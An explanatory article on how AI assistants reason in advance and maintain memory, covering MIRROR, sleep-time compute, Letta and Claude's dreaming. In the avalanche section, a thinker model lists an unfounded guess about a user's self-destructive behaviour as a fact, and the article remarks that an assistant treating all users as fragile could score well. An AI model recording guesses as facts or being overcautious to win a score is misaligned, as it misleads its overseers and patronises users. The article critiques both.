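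The result is also weak evidence about current models. All seven models tested came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and several generations have followed. Hsing observes that weaker models tended to improve more in relative terms, so a strong model might gain less. In the original CURATe tests, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 88.4% and OpenAI's o1-Preview 85.5%, both without a thinker. Later presentations of MIRROR, including a second 2026 abstract, report the same results for the same seven models. No independent replication or test on newer models appears to have been published.

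### The avalanche example

Hsing illustrates the system with the example of a user who has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from an avalanche. After some unrelated questions, the user asks about a backcountry skiing trip in the Alps. A good assistant should mention the trauma and perhaps suggest something else.

The thinker goes further in the goals strand, writing that the question might reveal a "subconscious desire to confront their trauma", a lapse in judgment, or a test of its understanding. The question came from a benchmark, so the last guess was correct. The strand leaves out more ordinary explanations, such as that the user has recovered, is going with a guide, doesn't know that backcountry routes cross avalanche terrain, or is asking because friends want to go.

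The controller then writes the new narrative, in which the earlier concern "has now solidified into a significant red flag", although the user has said nothing more. As the most important facts, it lists the user's PTSD, preference for concise answers and wide intellectual curiosity. It also lists that the user "is exhibiting potentially self-destructive behavior", and adds that this overshadows the other facts.

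A speculation about the user's mental state now sits in a list of facts beside something the user actually disclosed. The narrative does keep the word "potentially", leaves open whether the question is a cry for help, and includes a plan to respect the user's autonomy. In a mild reply, the responder expresses concern about the trip, offers to discuss it and suggests other activities.

This narrative cannot have improved a benchmark score, because the controller wrote it after the skiing question, which is the last scored message. The responder had an earlier narrative when it answered, and that one needed only to mention the trauma. The benchmark would not have penalised the speculation either, because the judge never sees the narrative. Every test request conflicts with the user's critical fact, so an assistant that treated all its users as fragile could score very well.

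### How a guess becomes a fact

If the user then changes the subject to novels, the controller receives new strands about novels and the old narrative about self-destructive behaviour, but not the skiing question. The narrative alone doesn't show whether the user reported such behaviour, a doctor diagnosed it, or an earlier model call inferred it from one question. If the controller shortens the phrase to "has shown self-destructive behaviour", it removes the doubt, and the next rewrite starts from that version.

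The monologue call could correct the mistake, because it reads the conversation. But it also reads its own earlier speculation, and after a change of subject, little would prompt it to return to the skiing question. The example shows a risk in the design, but Hsing does not measure how often guesses come to be treated as facts in this way.

Other memory systems do turn uncertain remarks into firm statements. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that rewrite conversations as stored facts. Given a tentative remark that a colleague named Alice had become an administrator, both products stored it as a plain fact every time, while a system that saved the original words never did.

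Kwon then measured how the wording of a memory affected five models' decisions on access requests from Alice, who had only the lowest access level. When the memory contained an unqualified statement that she was an administrator, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When the statement was that she was "probably" an administrator, two models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Adding an "unverified" label to the unqualified statement in mem0 reduced the wrong decisions but did not eliminate them.

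Kwon's uncertain claims came from users, whereas the claim about self-destructive behaviour in the avalanche example came from the thinker, which makes it harder to fix. Saving the original words would preserve a user's "probably", but no user mentioned self-destructive behaviour. The thinker has to record in the note that the claim is an inference and what it is based on.

The form of that record can affect whether its doubts survive compression. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared doubts written in brackets after a claim with doubts in a labelled field, such as "certainty: unverified". A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Under looser limits, the strongest model kept every doubt in both forms. The main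 danger in MIRROR is that the controller, which is told to name the most important facts, will count a guess among them. Lack of space is less likely to be a problem, because MIRROR allows 3,000 tokens.

A label would help only if the controller acted on it, and giving the controller the evidence too would be safer. In Kwon's access test, three models made no wrong decisions once they could check the memory against a reliable staff directory. MIRROR has no such directory for its users, but it has their messages. If the monologue call attached the skiing question to its guess, the controller could detect how little evidence supported the guess. This would add perhaps 30 tokens.

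## Reasoning before the question is asked: sleep-time compute

MIRROR's thinker works after every reply, on a conversation that is still changing. Advance reasoning should help more when the material stays the same and people keep returning to it, as with a contract or a code repository. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sleep-time Compute*. They did the work at Letta, whose platform grew out of MemGPT, and at the University of California, Berkeley. "Sleep time" is their term for the periods when an assistant would otherwise be idle.

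### How the method works

Lin and colleagues divide a prompt into a context c, which the system already has, and a question q, which arrives later. A model that reasons only when asked receives both together:

Model(q, c; B) → a

Here, B is the number of tokens the model may spend on reasoning and a is the answer. With sleep-time compute, the thinker first rewrites the context as c′, and the responder then answers from the new version with a smaller budget b:

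Thinker(c) → c′

Responder(q, c′; b) → a

In one test problem, a juggler has 240 balls. A quarter are tennis balls and the rest are golf balls. A third of the tennis balls are black, and a fifth of those are marked. A third of the golf balls are cyan, and half of those are marked. Before any question arrives, a thinker can work out that there are 60 tennis balls and 180 golf balls, and that 4 tennis balls and 30 golf balls are marked, for a total of 34. The question is how many balls are marked, so the responder can copy the answer from the notes. If the question had been how many golf balls are unmarked, the responder would have needed only one subtraction.

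The thinker writes its notes with a tool that replaces the whole text each time, and it may use the tool up to ten times. The responder receives the notes whatever the user asks, whereas a system that guesses the user's next reply throws away drafts that don't fit the actual reply.

The thinker is instructed to produce every logical conclusion and possible hypothesis and, when uncertain, to "state the most likely new facts that would replace the old facts". This does little harm in the juggler example, because the number of marked balls follows from arithmetic. But in notes about a person, the same instruction could lead the thinker to record a guess as fact, as in MIRROR's avalanche example.

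The responder's instructions also vary in how much they tell it to trust the notes. At the shortest setting, it must not recompute anything the notes already contain. At the longest, it must recheck any number before using it. The answers that use the least compute are therefore also the most likely to repeat a mistake in the notes.

### Savings on mathematics problems

The researchers made two sets of test problems by splitting existing problems in two. One set, Stateful GSM-Symbolic, contains 7,500 school-level word problems, which they gave to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They varied the amount of reasoning by using five prompts, from one that asked for a one-sentence answer to one that asked the model to check every step.

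Stateful AIME contains 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The last sentence of each problem is usually the question, and the rest is the context. One context describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. A thinker can work out that Bob, who goes second, can force a win whenever the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win, so the responder only has to count them. Lin and colleagues ran these problems on four reasoning models: o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

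On both sets, the responder could match the accuracy of ordinary reasoning with about a fifth of the answer-time tokens. The advantage was largest when the responder could use few tokens, and o1 gained little. On the word problems, ordinary reasoning was slightly more accurate at the highest token limits. The researchers suspect that the notes distracted the responder because they contained results the question did not need.

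Lin and colleagues also compared sleep-time compute with asking a model for several short answers and counting the problem as solved if any was right. This scoring gives the several-answer method an unrealistic advantage, since a real user would not know which answer to pick. Sleep-time compute still did better in most cases with the same number of answer-time tokens.

More advance work improved accuracy further. For the word problems, the researchers had the thinker write several independent versions of the notes and gave the responder all of them. Accuracy rose by up to 13% at a similar answer-time budget, though five versions generally worked better than ten. For the contest problems, they instead increased the thinker's reasoning effort, and accuracy rose by up to 18%.

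None of these comparisons counts the thinker's own tokens. They show that a user can get an equally good answer with less reasoning after the question, but the whole system may have done more work. The setting also favoured the thinker. In the AIME test, its instructions described the input as part of a contest problem, with the rest to come later, so the kind of question was predictable. An assistant that reads someone's old emails may never be asked about them.

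The researchers also had a model read the context, guess the most likely question and answer that one. This did far worse than sleep-time compute, so much of the benefit came from intermediate results that helped with questions the thinker had not predicted exactly.

### What the advance work costs

A model can save computation by thinking about a context once and using the resulting notes for several questions. To measure the saving, Lin and colleagues used o3-mini to write about ten extra questions for each of 1,595 word-problem contexts. In one context, a girl called Sofia gets out toys for her brother, and the original question is how many bouncy balls came in a tube. The extra questions include how many action figures there are and how many stickers there are in total. Both answers are steps toward the original answer, so one set of notes can help with nearly all the questions.

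The average cost per question is:

average cost = S/N + wT

S is the number of tokens the thinker uses in advance, N is the number of questions about the same context, and T is the number of tokens the responder uses for each answer. The weight w is the price of a token used at answer time divided by the price of one used in advance. Lin and colleagues set w to 10 because computing optimised for fast replies can cost roughly ten times as much.

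Suppose the thinker uses 20,000 tokens, and this reduces the responder's reasoning from 2,000 tokens per answer to 400. The table gives the average cost per question, with the cost of one advance token as the unit.

| Questions about the context | Without advance work | With advance work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 6,000 |

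Each answer saves 10 × (2,000 − 400) = 16,000, so the savings offset the advance work after 20,000 / 16,000 = 1.25 questions, which in practice means from the second question on. In the experiment, the average cost fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared a context. With only one question, the method compared less favourably on total cost.

These savings depend heavily on w. If an answer-time token costs only twice as much as an advance token, the example breaks even at the seventh question. If both cost the same, it breaks even at the 13th, and ten questions would cost 20% more with the thinker than without it. A company that pays the same price for tokens at any hour might still want a thinker to get faster answers, rather than to save money.

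The formula also assumes that users will ask about every context the thinker prepares. If they return to only one in four, the savings from that one must offset the tokens used to prepare all four, and the break-even point in the example rises from 1.25 questions to five for each context they return to. Casual chat may leave little reasoning to save. If the notes cut a reply's reasoning from 300 tokens to 100, it takes ten questions to offset 20,000 tokens used in advance, even with w at 10.

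If the context changes, the thinker may have to spend part or all of S again. The responder must also read the notes for every answer, which the formula leaves out. *MemoryCPT* (Lei, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of average for a memory system but counts the input and output tokens of every model call at their respective prices, which would be a better way to compare real products.

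### Which questions benefit

Lin and colleagues expected the thinker to help most when the question was easy to foresee. To test this, they used an older model, Llama 2 70B, to calculate how probable each word problem's question was, given its context. They sorted the problems into five groups by this score and compared the two methods at the responder's shortest setting. Sleep-time compute had a larger advantage in the groups with more predictable questions.

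The problem with the least predictable question in its set gives Isabella and Pavel 199 minutes to walk to a grocery store. They take 19 minutes to reach a library, 11 more to reach a park, and then twice as long as they have already walked to reach a mall. Before seeing the question, a thinker can work out that this takes 90 minutes and leaves 109. The question then adds that they wasted 48 minutes on coffee before setting out. The thinker could not have accounted for the coffee in advance, but the responder can still subtract 48 from 109.

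Lin and colleagues point out that the more predictable questions were also much simpler. Simple questions may benefit more because the notes already contain the whole answer, and the test cannot separate this effect from that of predictability.

A later experiment changed what the thinker worked on instead of sorting the questions. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called ProAct that predicts what the user will need next, scores each prediction and looks for evidence on the most valuable ones. The score gives equal weight to four things: relevance to the user, how much information the assistant lacks on the subject, how much the work would add to existing notes, and timeliness. Hu and colleagues ran ProAct through 200 simulated conversations and compared it with a version that did background research without predictions to guide it.

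| Version | Turns until the user had all essential information | Extra tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No background work | 8.11 | 0 |
| Unguided background work | 8.04 | 69,800 |
| Background work on predicted needs | 6.91 | 111,800 |

Unguided work barely helped. The guided version used more tokens, so the table alone does not prove that prediction made the difference, but it also did better in a smaller test that gave both versions the same search budget. It used about 93,000 extra tokens for every turn it saved. Raising the search budget from 4 to 16 increased the share of predictable needs that ProAct anticipated from 25% to 43%, but the number of turns did not keep falling.

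The conversations were built around predictable sequences of questions. For example, a user who learns that her employer matches retirement contributions then wants to know how to enrol. ProAct could also present the information it had prepared before the simulated user asked for it, and the user then skipped the question. Real conversations would probably offer fewer chances to anticipate questions this way.

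Preparing for one exact question is riskier than preparing results that many questions could use. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) gives an invented example in which four pieces of evidence arrive one second apart, the question comes at four seconds and the answer is due half a second later. With 3.5 seconds of processing time, a general index of the evidence is always ready, while guessing the question produces a correct answer on time only 60% of the time, because that is how often the guess is right. With 2.75 seconds, the index can't be finished in time, and guessing becomes the better choice. The notes on the juggler are more like an index than a guess, since they would have helped with several different questions.

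### Software and other long tasks

Lin and colleagues ended with a software case study using 33 past changes to two open-source programs, Aider and ComfyUI. Each change added a feature and modified at least three files. Before receiving the task, the thinker read descriptions of related changes, explored the code and summarised what it had learned. For comparison, a single agent received the same descriptions and the task together.

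When the agent had few steps available, advance work cut its answer-time tokens by a factor of up to about 1.5, much less than in mathematics. With a large budget, the agent that had done no advance work performed better, because it was more selective about which files to change and still found about as many of the right ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that the prepared agent had looked at more files and so tended to edit more of them.

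This is weak evidence about programming ability. The score compares the files the agent changed with the files the human developers changed, and doesn't measure whether the new code works. The related changes also seem to have included changes made after the one being tested. In the paper's example, the thinker prepares for ComfyUI's change number 931 by studying number 5293, which would not have existed yet. Both agents saw it, so the comparison between them is fair, but a thinker in real use would have less helpful material.

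*CodeNib* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it ran the official tests on 200 real software repair tasks. The system prepares searchable indexes of a repository and gives the agent a list of files to consider. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the best version repaired 79 faults, 13 more than an agent that explored the code on demand. That version removes the list once the agent opens its first source file. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation of the extra edits, because prepared material can help an agent start but hinder it later. However, CodeNib prepares indexes rather than written conclusions, so its results apply more to advance work in general than to a thinker's reasoning.

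Results are worse when the thinker has to prepare for something it cannot predict. *IdleSpec* (2026), by researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, tested sleep-time compute while an agent waits for a tool such as a web search. The thinker knows the task but not what the tool will return. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of research tasks, including results for the researchers' own method.

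| Model | No advance work | Sleep-time compute | IdleSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9% | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2% | 29.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% | 50.1% | 55.6% |

Sleep-time compute made no difference for two models and hurt the third. The researchers blame invented details in the notes, which later misled the agent. On the mid-level tasks, Qwen3.5-4B used about as many answer-time tokens with the notes (7,048) as without them (7,126). These are small or older models, and Lin and colleagues designed their method for known documents, so this is a harder test than the original. Sleep-time compute did somewhat better in a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, where the share of entries above the median rose from 40.1% to 59.1%, although the share that won medals did not change.

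In IdleSpec, the thinker drafts several plans while the tool runs, some assuming success and others assuming failure. The agent then reads the tool's result alongside the plans, which it may ignore. On the mid-level tasks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 31.8% with this method. It scored 32.2% when it made a new plan after each result, but that took twice as many answer-time tokens.

The plans helped only when the model was free to ignore them. On 50 search questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.3% when it could treat the plans as suggestions and 57.3% when it had to follow them, the same as with no advance work. An instruction not to recompute anything in the notes, like the one Lin and colleagues used at their shortest setting, seems unwise when the notes contain predictions.

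### Preparing notes on past conversations

For a personal assistant, the known material is often the record of earlier sessions, and researchers disagree about how much of it a thinker should work through in advance. *Panini* (2026) supports doing most of the work early. Its system turns new material into a network of linked questions and answers as it arrives. At answer time, the system retrieves information by following the links, without any further calls to a language model for that step. It had the best average score on six question-answering tests and gave the responder 2 to 30 times less text to read than competing systems.

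*Test-Time Memory Construction* (2026) supports waiting for the question before writing notes. Its system, T²Mem, prepares only brief descriptions of past sessions beforehand. When a question arrives, it writes notes for that question and goes back to the original sessions if something is missing. In tests using Qwen3.5-27B on long conversations, it was more accurate than three systems that write their notes in advance, and it used a similar number of tokens. It also kept details such as specific quantities better.

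The difference makes sense for personal records, because a thinker that summarises a conversation before the question arrives has to choose which details to drop. It can keep all of a maths problem that is only a few sentences long. T²Mem achieves its accuracy by doing more of the work while the user waits, so prepared notes might still be better for a voice assistant.

Prepared material can also go out of date. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studied saved copies of the internal state that Llama 3.1 8B had reached after reading a document. Updating them required rebuilds that took a large fraction of the original work. When Shepard supplied a correction beside the saved state, the model sometimes ignored it, depending on the wording. Written notes are easier to edit, but a thinker's conclusions can also go stale. For example, if a user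 moves house, the thinker may correct her address but leave an outdated note about her commute.

### Letta's background agent

Letta turned the research into a product at the same time. Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), a launch post with the same title as the paper, describes two agents that share a memory. The main agent talks to the user, calls tools and searches old conversations. Only the background agent can edit core memory, the part that is always in the main agent's context window.

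Letta split replying and note-keeping between two agents because combining them had slowed MemGPT's replies and tended to leave its notes disorganised. Letta recommended a stronger model for the background agent, since nobody is waiting for it. The main agent can read the notes at any time, even while the background agent is still revising them.

The core memory consists of blocks. Letta's *Sleep-time agents*, an earlier guide that labels the feature experimental, defines a block as a labelled section of the context window with a character limit. By default, the background agent runs after every five steps of the main agent and receives the new messages. Developers can change this interval, but the guide advises against running the agent much more often because the cost rises and the benefit shrinks. Since the schedule counts the main agent's steps, the background agent does not keep running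 when the main agent is idle.

Letta's newer documentation calls the process "dreaming", as does Anthropic for its own version. According to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, background agents review recent conversations, pick out useful lessons and update the memory. Users can set this to happen after a certain number of steps or whenever the system condenses a full context window. The second option makes sense because details are most likely to drop out of the context during condensing.

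Ordinary text files have replaced the blocks. Letta's *MemFS* describes a folder of notes tracked by Git, a program that developers use to record changes to their code. The main agent sees the files in one subfolder on every turn and opens the others only when they seem relevant. A background agent edits its own working copy, so the main agent can keep working at the same time.

If the notes are kept in Git, a detail lost in a rewrite stays in the history, and anyone who notices it is missing can restore it. But the history contains only earlier versions of the notes, so comparing them won't reveal a guess that was wrong from the start.

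With an optional setting, the agent reviews and revises proposed changes in a second background conversation before they take effect. This uses more tokens and may catch careless errors, but Letta points out that the agent does not ask the user for approval. The user still learns about a change only by opening the files.

### One edit, many agents

Several agents can share one block. According to Letta's *Shared memory*, when one agent changes it, all the others see the new text immediately. If an assistant has separate agents for travel and shopping, the user has to mention a new address only once. A wrong note also misleads every agent that shares the block.

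The housing and rewards company Bilt uses this design to recommend restaurants and other local businesses to its members. In a customer case study, Letta reports that Bilt runs more than a million agents. Strong models process transaction data in batches and write what they find into shared memory blocks. Faster, cheaper models then read the blocks to make recommendations in real time. A member may have separate agents for dining and other categories, so a mistaken conclusion about her tastes could affect several kinds of offer.

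The case study does not give the number of agents attached to any one block, but Letta's documentation also suggests a block of general settings that every agent in a system reads. In a system of Bilt's size, one edit to that block would change more than a million agents at once. Bilt's lead engineer, Andrew Fitz, says he can already switch all users to a different model in a minute.

The only evidence that the recommendations are good is remarks by Bilt's own staff, such as colleagues who recognised themselves in the notes on their travel preferences. The case study reports no error rate and no comparison with Bilt's previous scoring system. These omissions matter more if the notes eventually replace the records they were based on. Letta's Charles Packer told R&D World that companies will one day find their "canonical information" about customers in an agent's memory.

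Developers can limit the damage by making a block read-only, which Letta recommends for company policies and other text that should not change. A thinker's notes cannot be read-only, because the thinker has to edit them. If two agents rewrite the same block at the same time, the version saved last replaces the other. Adding a line avoids this problem. Full rewrites keep notes short, but they are the riskiest edits when several agents share the notes.

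## Reviewing past sessions: Claude's dreaming

Anthropic's version of dreaming works on past sessions, whereas Letta's background agent revises its notes every few steps, often during a conversation. Anthropic announced the feature at a developer conference on May 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). It is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs AI agents for developers. Each agent can keep notes in a memory store that persists between sessions.

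### How a dream works

Agents in this service write notes as they work, and each note reflects only the session in which the agent wrote it. Over many sessions, their store of notes fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's documentation describes a dream as a job that reads the store and the logs of past sessions, then writes a second, reorganised store. The dream merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new conclusions. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, one dream can cover up to 100 sessions.

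According to AI Learning, a set of online study notes, a coordinating agent gives each session log to a separate sub-agent. The sub-agent reads that log and the current store, and lists new facts, corrections and conflicts. The coordinator then combines the lists into the new store. *Claude Managed Agents*, a developer guide, states that a dream also turns relative dates into absolute ones. In the dinner example, a note about cooking for guests "on Saturday" would mislead the responder a week later unless it gave the date.

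Developers can start a dream on a schedule, at the end of a task or by hand. A dream may take tens of minutes. According to Mint's *Claude can now 'dream'*, developers can tell it what to focus on, such as coding preferences rather than temporary debugging.

The original store stays intact. A developer can compare it with the new one and discard the result, or let changes take effect automatically. Like Letta's Git history, the comparison shows what changed but not whether the change is correct, so a reviewer still has to check the log.

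Anthropic charges its standard token prices for dreams, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions reviewed. If the same model dreams and answers, tokens used for dreaming are no cheaper than tokens used for answering, so better answers are a stronger reason to use dreaming than lower bills.

Harvey, a legal AI company and Anthropic customer, used dreaming to help its agents remember lessons between sessions, such as workarounds for particular file types. Anthropic reports in the launch post that completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's tests. *memory and dreaming self learning agents talk*, a set of notes on an Anthropic presentation, attributes the figure to one legal benchmark.

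A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means Harvey's agents started at about 17% or lower. They may have kept failing at the same few obstacles, which a good note could help them get past. The launch post doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks, or separate the effect of dreaming from that of the notes the agents wrote while working.

### Four layers of memory

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on November 6, provides more detailed evidence. It covers knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions, but not retraining or the summaries that let a single long conversation continue. 박 (2026) describes the four layers of this memory in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a summary for Korean developers. The last column of the table below applies them to the dinner example.

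| Layer | How a later session uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs of requests, actions and observations | The agent searches or rereads them to check what happened | Monday's whole conversation |
| Notes the agent thought worth keeping | The agent opens the relevant file | "Allergic to peanuts (doctor's advice)" |
| A wiki, meaning pages on each topic with links between them | The agent follows the links | A page on food, with links to the allergy and past menus |
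| A short text loaded into every session | The agent has it from the start | "Peanut allergy: see food page" |

Dreaming works on every layer above the logs. It corrects notes, links pages and chooses which lines belong in the short text at the top. Every session includes that text, so an agent doesn't need to search for it or even know there is anything to search for, but any mistake in it also reaches every session.

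The top layer also has to stay short. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the research, cites a warning in the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that Claude follows long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code's automatic memory loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main file, which serves as an index to the rest of the memory. Much of the dreaming at this level involves moving details to lower layers and leaving links in their place.

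### Learning from corrected answers

An agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Anthropic tested this on Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench), using a task in which Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After answering each one, Claude sees the correct answer and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, and only the folder of notes carries over.

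The models differed in how they used the corrections:

| Model | What it wrote in its notes |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses about what had gone wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reference document that separated checked facts from unconfirmed ones |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections of wrong ones |
| Claude Opus 5 | Tested rules and the reasons for trusting them, earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls |

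Opus 5 was the first of these models to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing an explanation, testing it and saving the result as a rule for later questions. Its average score was 0.564 without memory and about 0.82 with it. Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 to 0.838, and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. All three models scored about the same with memory, but the two newer ones gained less from it because they scored higher without it.

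Anthropic also tested how much guidance the models needed. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only needed to be told that a memory folder was available. When told to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory, possibly because a list of failures leaves out the methods that worked.

Older models needed more explicit instructions. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten without a reminder. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes first and explicitly test its explanations nearly doubled its score.

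These results concern notes that an agent wrote during its own work, so they give little evidence about what a background thinker adds. As in *Reflexion*, the agent also received feedback that a personal assistant's thinker rarely gets.

### What to write down in Pokémon Red

Anthropic also had Claude play *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player explores a map and earns badges by defeating gym leaders. The game takes many thousands of steps, so early events no longer fit in the context window. Each model could write and read notes in a folder.

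After about 10,000 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had nine files in two folders, plus one main file, and four badges. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report, puts the older model's notes at almost a million characters and the newer one's at about 43,000.

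Claude 3.7 Sonnet often created a separate file for a battle, an item or a character it met. The state of the game kept changing, so these files quickly went out of date and the model spent more and more time tidying them. It once spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine, without moving in the game.

Fable 5 recorded only what the game would not show it again. It wrote down its plans and the strategies it had tested because it would otherwise lose them, but not its money or position, which were always on screen. The main file contained its current goal, its plans for the gyms and its rules for using the memory. The two folders held directions for routes and advice on how the game works.

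One of Fable 5's rules may be based on a coincidence. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, the model changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded on the next try. It then wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three or more failures. But catching a creature depends partly on chance, so the eighth attempt might have succeeded anyway. Even if the note accurately describes what happened, one success is weak evidence for the rule.

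The comparison between the models is also weak evidence that fewer notes lead to more badges. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that it covers only one game per model, as described by the company that makes the models. The newer model was probably better at many things besides taking notes. *On getting unstuck*, an essay on Claude's eventual victory in the game, describes gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and the ability to drop a failing approach, along with better tools. A more informative test would give the same model both sets of notes, or have it play under two different rules for writing them.

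### The wrong note at Mount Moon

In another part of the Pokémon experiment, Anthropic tested whether dreaming could correct a mistake in the notes. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with an entrance in the west and an exit in the east. A Pokémon Center, where the player's creatures recover, is near the entrance. A player who steps off a nearby ledge lands back on the road to the mountain and cannot climb back up.

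Claude used the Pokémon Center as a landmark but wrongly recorded that it was on the east side of the mountain. When it left the building, Claude therefore said that Mount Moon was behind it and marked the cave as finished in its notes. A few steps later, it dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had walked too far west but was still on the correct side of the mountain, and it left the wrong note in place.

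Claude fell off the same ledge three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop rather than keep going in circles, but the test program sent an automatic reply to continue. Claude then walked back to Pewter City, the last town before the mountain, to heal and buy supplies. It hadn't reached Cerulean City when the run ended.

Anthropic then ran a dream on the folder that contained the wrong note. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, Claude went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

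Each fall gave Claude a reason to doubt the note, but Claude kept using the note to explain the falls. During the dream, the model did not have to choose its next move and could check the note itself, which is a plausible advantage of a separate thinker. The log was essential because the false entry about having finished the cave was also recent, so a rule of keeping the latest value could have preserved it.

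The test shows that a dream can repair a mistake the researchers already knew about, but not how often dreams find unknown mistakes or damage correct notes. Another useful test would require an agent to reread its own log after the second fall. If that agent also escaped, the benefit would come from checking the log, and no background thinker would be necessary.

A log can also contain the mistake. The session log at Mount Moon included Claude's claim that it had passed the mountain, along with the actions and observations that contradicted it. The thinker had to trust the record of the route over Claude's comments on it. For a personal assistant, much of the log is what the user typed. If a user gives the wrong date for a flight, a note repeating that date will match the log and still be wrong.

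An earlier Claude model made a similar mistake at the same place. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes how the model reappeared at a nearby Pokémon Center and wrongly concluded that it had got through the cave. It then deleted all its notes on Mount Moon, which could have been recovered only from the raw log.

### How one error reaches later notes

Work outside Anthropic suggests that the Mount Moon problem is common. The article *Designing Agentic Memory in 2026* argues that most teams build ways to store and retrieve notes but neglect updating, compressing and forgetting them. Wrong entries then build up unnoticed and interfere with every later search.

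Dreaming supplies the missing steps by rewriting, which can introduce new mistakes. A dream over many sessions should do less damage than MIRROR's rewrite after every turn, if *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* is right that fewer, larger updates are safer. Unlike MIRROR's controller, a dream also reads the logs.

That protection weakens as the history grows. An agent that has worked through 1,000 sessions has ten times as many logs as a single dream can read. If each dream covers only the newest 100, it can't check older notes against their logs, and any mistake that the first dream missed may survive the later ones. A developer could include some old sessions in each dream. Choosing them would be easier if each note named the session it came from, much as reflections in *Generative Agents* cite numbered evidence.

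Checking for contradictions may also miss a change in certainty. In Kwon's tests, the memory products recorded a tentative remark about Alice's promotion as fact. The resulting note doesn't contradict the log about who Alice is or what her new job would be, but it omits the doubt, so a thinker would have to look specifically for missing doubts.

Errors can spread between agents as well as over time. Anthropic promotes dreaming as a way to find patterns that no single agent could see, including "workflows that agents converge on". Agreement among several agents is good evidence if they reached the same conclusion separately. But suppose one agent wrongly records that a certain file type cannot be opened, and 20 others read the note and avoid such files. Their logs would contain 20 sessions that follow the same practice because of one mistake. To detect this, the thinker would need to know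 which notes each agent had read.

Since rechecking every note would be too expensive, Anthropic's researchers suggest checking some more often than others. According to Qubit, they single out notes that go out of date easily and notes that the model uses a lot. The counts of helpful and misleading uses in *Agentic Context Engineering* could also help show which notes to check. At Mount Moon, the note about the Pokémon Center would have had a poor record after three falls. But this only works if the agent blames the right note, and Claude blamed its own sense of direction instead.

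### Building a wiki from company files

A dream can also organise material that no agent has yet taken notes on. Anthropic tried this with the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The collection has about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, hundreds of times more than fits in a context window.

Across 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked pages about them, merged duplicate pages, and checked statements against the original documents. Each session continued from the last, and the agents coordinated through a shared log. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the company and scored the answers against a list of criteria.

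Using only the wiki, Claude met 13% of the criteria after two dreaming sessions and 48% after 128. With only a search tool, it met 53%. With both, its score rose from 54% to 61% as the wiki grew, and it used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone.

This test comes closest to measuring what a background thinker adds over a model that works only when asked. The thinker's wiki added eight percentage points to the score of a model that could already search the files, and it made answering cheaper. But search alone scored higher than the wiki alone, even after 128 sessions. The test had only 25 questions, so a few that happened to suit the wiki could account for much of the gain.

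The saving does not account for the tokens used to build the wiki. Suppose each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, an invented figure. The wiki would then take 64 million tokens to build. If each question saved 20,000 tokens, it would take 3,200 questions to make up for that, not counting the tokens needed to keep the pages up to date. A large company might ask that many in a few weeks, but a small team might never reach that number.

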